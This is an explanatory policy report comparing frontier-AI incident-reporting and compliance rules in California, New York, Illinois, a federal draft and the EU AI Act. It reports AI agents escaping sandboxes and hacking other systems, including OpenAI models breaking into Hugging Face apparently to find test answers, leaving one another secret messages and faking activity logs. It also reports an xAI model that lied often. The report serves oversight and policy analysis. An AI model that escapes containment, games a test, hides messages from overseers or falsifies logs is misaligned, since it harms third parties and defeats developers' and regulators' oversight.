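All three state laws set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The federal draft has a similar rule. SB 1047 had no separate deadline for emergencies, though its general deadline was only 72 hours.

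The 24-hour rule applies only to danger from a "critical safety incident", and under the state definitions a loss of control isn't one until it has caused death or injury. On a literal reading, the rule would not apply if the agent were inside the clinic's systems and a patient's treatment were about to fail. It would apply after the first patient was injured, if others were still in danger.

This was probably a drafting accident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the 24-hour rule in July 2025, and legislators narrowed the definition in September. New York and Illinois then copied both. A court might interpret the rule more sensibly, and any responsible company would call the clinic anyway, but an emergency rule should not depend on either. The federal draft avoids the problem because its definition of loss of control does not require an injury.

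### Who can read the reports

SB 1047 would have sent incident reports directly to California's attorney general, who could sue over violations. SB 53 sends them to an emergency office, which may pass them to other agencies. New York's office must consider sharing them with the attorney general but does not have to share them. Illinois sends them to both its emergency agency and its attorney general. Companies may be more candid with an agency that cannot sue them, but California's attorney general may be less likely to spot a pattern of violations.

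All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests, so the public won't see them. SB 1047 similarly exempted safety protocols and audit reports sent to the attorney general, but AGORA's copy of the bill doesn't expressly exempt incident reports. Some of those might have become public, unless another exemption applied.

Instead, each state will publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These may be of limited use. So few companies train frontier models that a detailed account of one escape could identify the developer, and leaving out the details would give other companies little to learn from.

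The state reports are short and need not explain what caused the incident or what the developer has done to prevent another. Developers may amend a report if they learn more. New York's new office could ask for more, since Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets it consider rules on information after an incident.

The reporting sections also do not require a developer to warn the company whose server its agent entered. That company could file its own report, because all three states must give the public a way to do so. But the company might not know that an AI agent was responsible. State officials also need not review reports from the public, although they must review those from developers.

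The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under the draft, the director of the federal centre could order an extra audit after a critical safety incident. None of the state laws gives that power to the recipient of an incident report.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. Both use the term "serious incident", which covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition requires harm, but covers more kinds of harm than the state laws do. If the agent destroyed $900 million of data, this would very likely count as serious harm to property.

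Article 73 of the act requires providers of high-risk systems to report an incident to national authorities once they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They normally have 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, providers may not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation of the causes. The reporting sections of the California, New York and Illinois laws have no equivalent rule.

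The fundamental-rights category could cover hiring software that discriminates against older applicants. Colorado's repealed 2024 act had a comparable duty.

For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires reports to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" and sets no number of days. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show compliance, supplies the deadlines:

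| Type of incident | Initial report due after becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

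The code gives companies more time to report a death than to report a cybersecurity breach. This makes sense if the deadline is meant to contain damage, since a stolen model or an ongoing attack can do further harm each day.

In the invented case, the code appears to require a report by day 7 whether or not anyone is injured, though this is less certain if no one is. The act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, so a developer could argue that a break-in without serious harm does not qualify, and that the code only sets deadlines for incidents that already meet the definition. The AI Office could reply that a separate deadline for the theft of model weights would make little sense if such a theft counted only after it had caused some other harm.

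The code also asks for much more information than the states do. Companies must update their reports on unresolved incidents at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must analyse its root cause and report related patterns. These can include data on near misses, which a company may have to report only after a serious incident.

### The agent escapes of 2026

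The invented case resembles real ones. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December Reuters article about a Bloomberg report. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to the same article.

Of the three state laws, only California's applied during 2026. New York's reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same start date for Illinois's act. If an escape injured nobody and the agent did not deceive its developer in the way SB 53 describes, California required no incident report. The New York and Illinois laws would not have required one either, even if they had been in force.

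California might still learn something about such an escape from a large developer's regular summary to the state, which would have to include the escape if the developer had assessed it as a catastrophic risk from internal use. But the next summary could be three months away, and SB 53 does not require a new assessment after an escape.

In Europe, the main dispute is over whether the rules apply to tests. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, published by The Next Web in October 2026, says that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions. A developer can argue that it never meant to test in the real world, and the Commission can answer that the agent ended up there and that the other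 company needed protection regardless of the developer's intent.

Both companies made their cases public, which the state laws would not have done, since official reports are confidential. But voluntary disclosure depends on a company's willingness to accept embarrassment. A company with a worse record, or one about to raise money, may decide not to disclose.

### Whether near misses should count

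An injury requirement keeps trivial reports out. Some limit is necessary because, under the federal draft, a "failure" of a model's risk-mitigation measures could include every harmful answer that gets past a filter. If a model handled a billion requests a day and its safeguards failed once in ten million, its developer would have to file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. The few important ones would be easy to miss.

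Narrow definitions also reduce legal risk. A company can usually tell whether somebody has been injured more easily than whether an event "demonstrably" increased the risk of a catastrophe. Under the federal draft, a wrong guess could bring a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. Companies would have reason to report almost anything, or to have lawyers review every engineer's description of a fault. A report might also help a plaintiff in a later lawsuit. New York's act reduces that risk slightly, because it creates no private right to sue and lets large developers argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026).

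California's working group had also advised starting with a narrow set of harms. A new agency learning to handle reports might do better with a few serious ones than with thousands of minor ones.

The reply is that near misses show how a disaster could happen while there is still time to prevent it. Let $q$ be the chance that an escape injures someone. If each escape is independent, the chance that a state with an injury rule has received no report after $n$ escapes is

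$$(1-q)^n$$

If one escape in 100 causes an injury, a state that requires reports only of escapes that cause injury has about a 60 percent chance of having received none after 50 escapes. A state that required a report of every escape would have 50 reports to check for a common fault. The true injury rate is unknown, partly because nobody has to report harmless escapes.

Aviation regulators have accepted this argument for decades. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and pilots and others can use it to report dangerous situations that did not end in an accident. The system keeps their identities confidential, and someone who unintentionally broke a rule can avoid a penalty by reporting promptly. Because reporting is voluntary, the system is better evidence for collecting near misses than for fining companies that fail to report them. Confidentiality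 is also harder to keep for AI developers, because there are far fewer of them than pilots.

The argument for reporting near misses is especially strong for stolen weights. A developer can't recall a copied model, and a thief may use it for months before it hurts anyone. By then, a report is too late to help officials find the copy or warn likely targets. Bullock sums up critical safety incidents as thefts of weights and alarming behaviour by models, which is what most people would expect the term to mean. That summary fits the federal draft much better than the state laws, under which a theft alone does not count as a critical safety incident.

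Injuries are also a poor trigger for reporting because the developer may never learn of them. The developer can find evidence of an escape in its own logs, but a patient's injury would be in the clinic's records. A developer that quietly shut down its agent on day 2 might have no reason to ask the clinic about injuries, and might therefore never form the reasonable belief that starts the reporting period under New York's law.

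The objections to trivial reports and legal uncertainty do not justify excluding every harmless escape. A legislature could require prompt reports whenever somebody steals a model's weights or an agent enters a third party's system without permission, and let developers summarise smaller failures every three months. Thefts and unauthorised entries are easy to define and should be much rarer than filter failures. New York's office might be able to require some of these reports without new legislation, because its rulemaking power covers additional reporting that would "facilitate safety and transparency". But a company would probably challenge a rule that brought back harmless escapes, since the legislature had removed them from the definition.

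## Whether the surviving duties are carried out

A duty can survive every amendment and still achieve nothing if companies ignore it or nobody can tell whether they comply. Officials have to read what companies send them, and someone has to settle what words such as "in detail" mean. Penalties must be large enough to affect a company's decisions. Because developers hold most of the evidence, people who work for or with them also need a safe way to disclose a breach.

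| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| Who can settle vague terms | Mainly the courts; the reporting section allows regulations only on equivalent federal rules | The new office, by regulation | Mainly the courts; the agency sets the form of some filings |
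| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only California's SB 53 has been in force long enough to have a record.

### The frameworks companies published

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher cites a count of 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, before SB 53 applied. At least two companies responded to the act by writing a separate document for legal purposes.

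Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before the act took effect. Gallagher finds the framework much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk without tying any binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's core commitment, which was to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. California could not penalise the change because the commitment was not in the framework. The content of both documents is consistent with the act's incentive for companies to promise little.

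In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to address both California's and the EU's rules. OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But the newer document is broader in at least one respect, since it has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, while the Preparedness Framework reportedly has no assessment for loss of control. The extra category may come more from the EU's rules than from California's, because the EU's code of practice names the same four risks.

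### Alleged breaches

The main public accusations come from one nonprofit, the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety promises. Gallagher's article presents the group's work. No court or agency is known to have confirmed any of the accusations.

The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. A company that writes its own rules can thus also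 interpret them after a release, and California has no regulator with clear power to settle the matter.

Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, then said that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven.

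The accusation that OpenAI left out risk tiers is the strongest because it requires the least interpretation. OpenAI's legal framework commits it to assigning each new model a risk tier in each of the four categories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to its evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. It may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their legal framework.

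In February, the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI. By September, Bonta had announced an investigation into a different matter, a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company. At a conference on 30 September, he called OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). As far as public reporting shows, he had not sued any developer under SB 53 by early December.

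### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models used a previously unknown flaw in the only internal service with an outside connection to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, apparently to find the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

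On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local also quotes the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her remark is striking because her committee had shaped the bill, but it shows how little legislators could see rather than how companies behaved.

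The office's reading was reasonable on the facts known in early August, since nobody had been hurt. Later that month, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That could have brought the break-in under SB 53's deception category, which requires no injury. KQED treats the incident as excluded because it happened during a safety evaluation, but that evaluation measured hacking, not deception. The state could therefore have argued that OpenAI had to report the incident. There is no sign that the office reconsidered.

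METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI limited what they examined. Their review covered 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

### What the state has disclosed

The emergency office receives reports through a confidential online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers submit their regular summaries of risks from internal use through the same portal. The office has apparently not published how many reports or summaries it has received.

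The office's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the summary to give anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. It goes to the legislature and the governor, and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act does not require the annual summary to cover the summaries on internal use.

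The break-in at Hugging Face would not meet the reporting threshold as the office interprets it, so the first summary could leave out the best-known AI incident of the year. If the summary lists no incidents, legislators will not know whether nothing reportable happened, companies read the definition narrowly, or someone broke the law by failing to report an incident.

### People who could reveal a breach

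The known problems of 2026 came to light through a victim, a watchdog reading public documents, journalists, and companies that chose to disclose them. None is known to have emerged through an SB 53 report.

Employees might know more, but the act's whistleblower protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). An engineer who maintains a company's research network and notices agents moving between machines might not qualify. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Illinois uses the same category of employee.

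Large developers must give employees who do qualify an anonymous internal reporting channel, and a whistleblower who wins a retaliation case can recover attorneys' fees, National Law Review notes. The attorney general must start publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Those summaries may provide more information about compliance than the emergency office's summaries, because employees can report violations as well as dangers.

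### Penalties against revenue

For a company with revenue of $500 million, the level at which SB 53's main duties begin, the maximum penalty for one violation is

$$\frac{\$1\text{ million}}{\$500\text{ million}} = 0.2\%$$

of a year's revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, close to the annual rate that Gallagher gives for Anthropic in early 2026, it is 0.005 percent, or about 26 minutes of revenue. If a safety test delayed a release by a week and cost that company just 1 percent of the week's revenue, the loss would be about $3.8 million. Skipping the test and paying the maximum fine would be cheaper, even if the company were certain to be caught.

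If three models each lack tiers in four categories, that might count as three violations or as twelve, so the maximum fine could be $3 million or $12 million. Even $12 million is small compared with the penalties in Canada's Bill C-36. The lower of the bill's two rates, 3 percent of revenue, would come to $600 million for the company with $20 billion in revenue. The publicity from an official finding probably deters a large developer more than the fine does, but there would be no such publicity unless the attorney general brought a case.

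### Preparations in New York and Illinois

New York put its new office in a department that already supervises banks and insurers. Developers must pay for the office, so it depends less on the state budget than a tax-funded unit would. It can also write rules, which may matter more than its budget. For example, it could define describing an assessment "in detail" as naming the tests, the results and the risk tier, which could prevent some of the disputes California has had.

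In Illinois, large frontier developers will pay their share of the emergency agency's administrative costs. From January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the agency will publish a list of those that file, according to Morrison Foerster. The list will show the public which companies accept that they are covered. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed.

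There may not yet be enough people qualified to carry out Illinois's audits, even though few companies are large enough to need one. An auditor must be independent and have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, but most people with the right experience have worked for a frontier developer or may want to. Accounting firms have long experience of auditing but little of testing AI models.

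*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. The state is competing with AI companies for experts. By the time the report appeared, one of its writers had moved to the state's emergency office, but another had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

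A shortage of qualified auditors could also put developers in breach. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists failure to obtain an audit among the violations that carry civil penalties. The attorney general would have to decide whether to penalise a company that had looked for a qualified auditor and found none. The more likely danger is that companies and the state will accept weak auditors to meet the deadline.

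Two California laws signed in 2026 may help. AB 1405 creates an enrolment process and minimum standards for AI auditors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations, which a California Assembly analysis calls "super-auditors" because they could judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. Neither law requires companies to hire them, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), but Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will use outside monitors. If they do in 2027, some auditors will have experience before Illinois's duty begins.

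### Whether companies behaved differently

SB 53 has so far changed companies' documents more clearly than their decisions. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, and the act did not stop them from doing so.

Turning a voluntary practice into law still has value. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, observes that SB 53 formalises what a few developers already did and compels the others to do it too. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI had no duty under it to follow the rule. If a company did the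 same now, the attorney general could at least challenge that excuse in court.

Competition makes this protection more useful. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting that they had them could have forced the company to slow down while rivals continued. Anthropic had cited the same competitive pressure in support of SB 53. The act requires large developers to keep publishing frameworks but allows them to promise less in them.

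Gallagher concludes that audits will achieve little unless someone other than the companies sets minimum standards, as an independent board does for financial accounts. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, defends SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a compromise in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop methods for reaching them.

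Hadfield later advised California on strengthening its law. Under the recommendations, published on 18 November 2026, the state would set baseline standards, require independent checks throughout a model's training and use, and widen incident reporting. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input. The bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier included audits and a shutdown capability.

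In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He planned to issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could begin preparing before the bills passed, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*.
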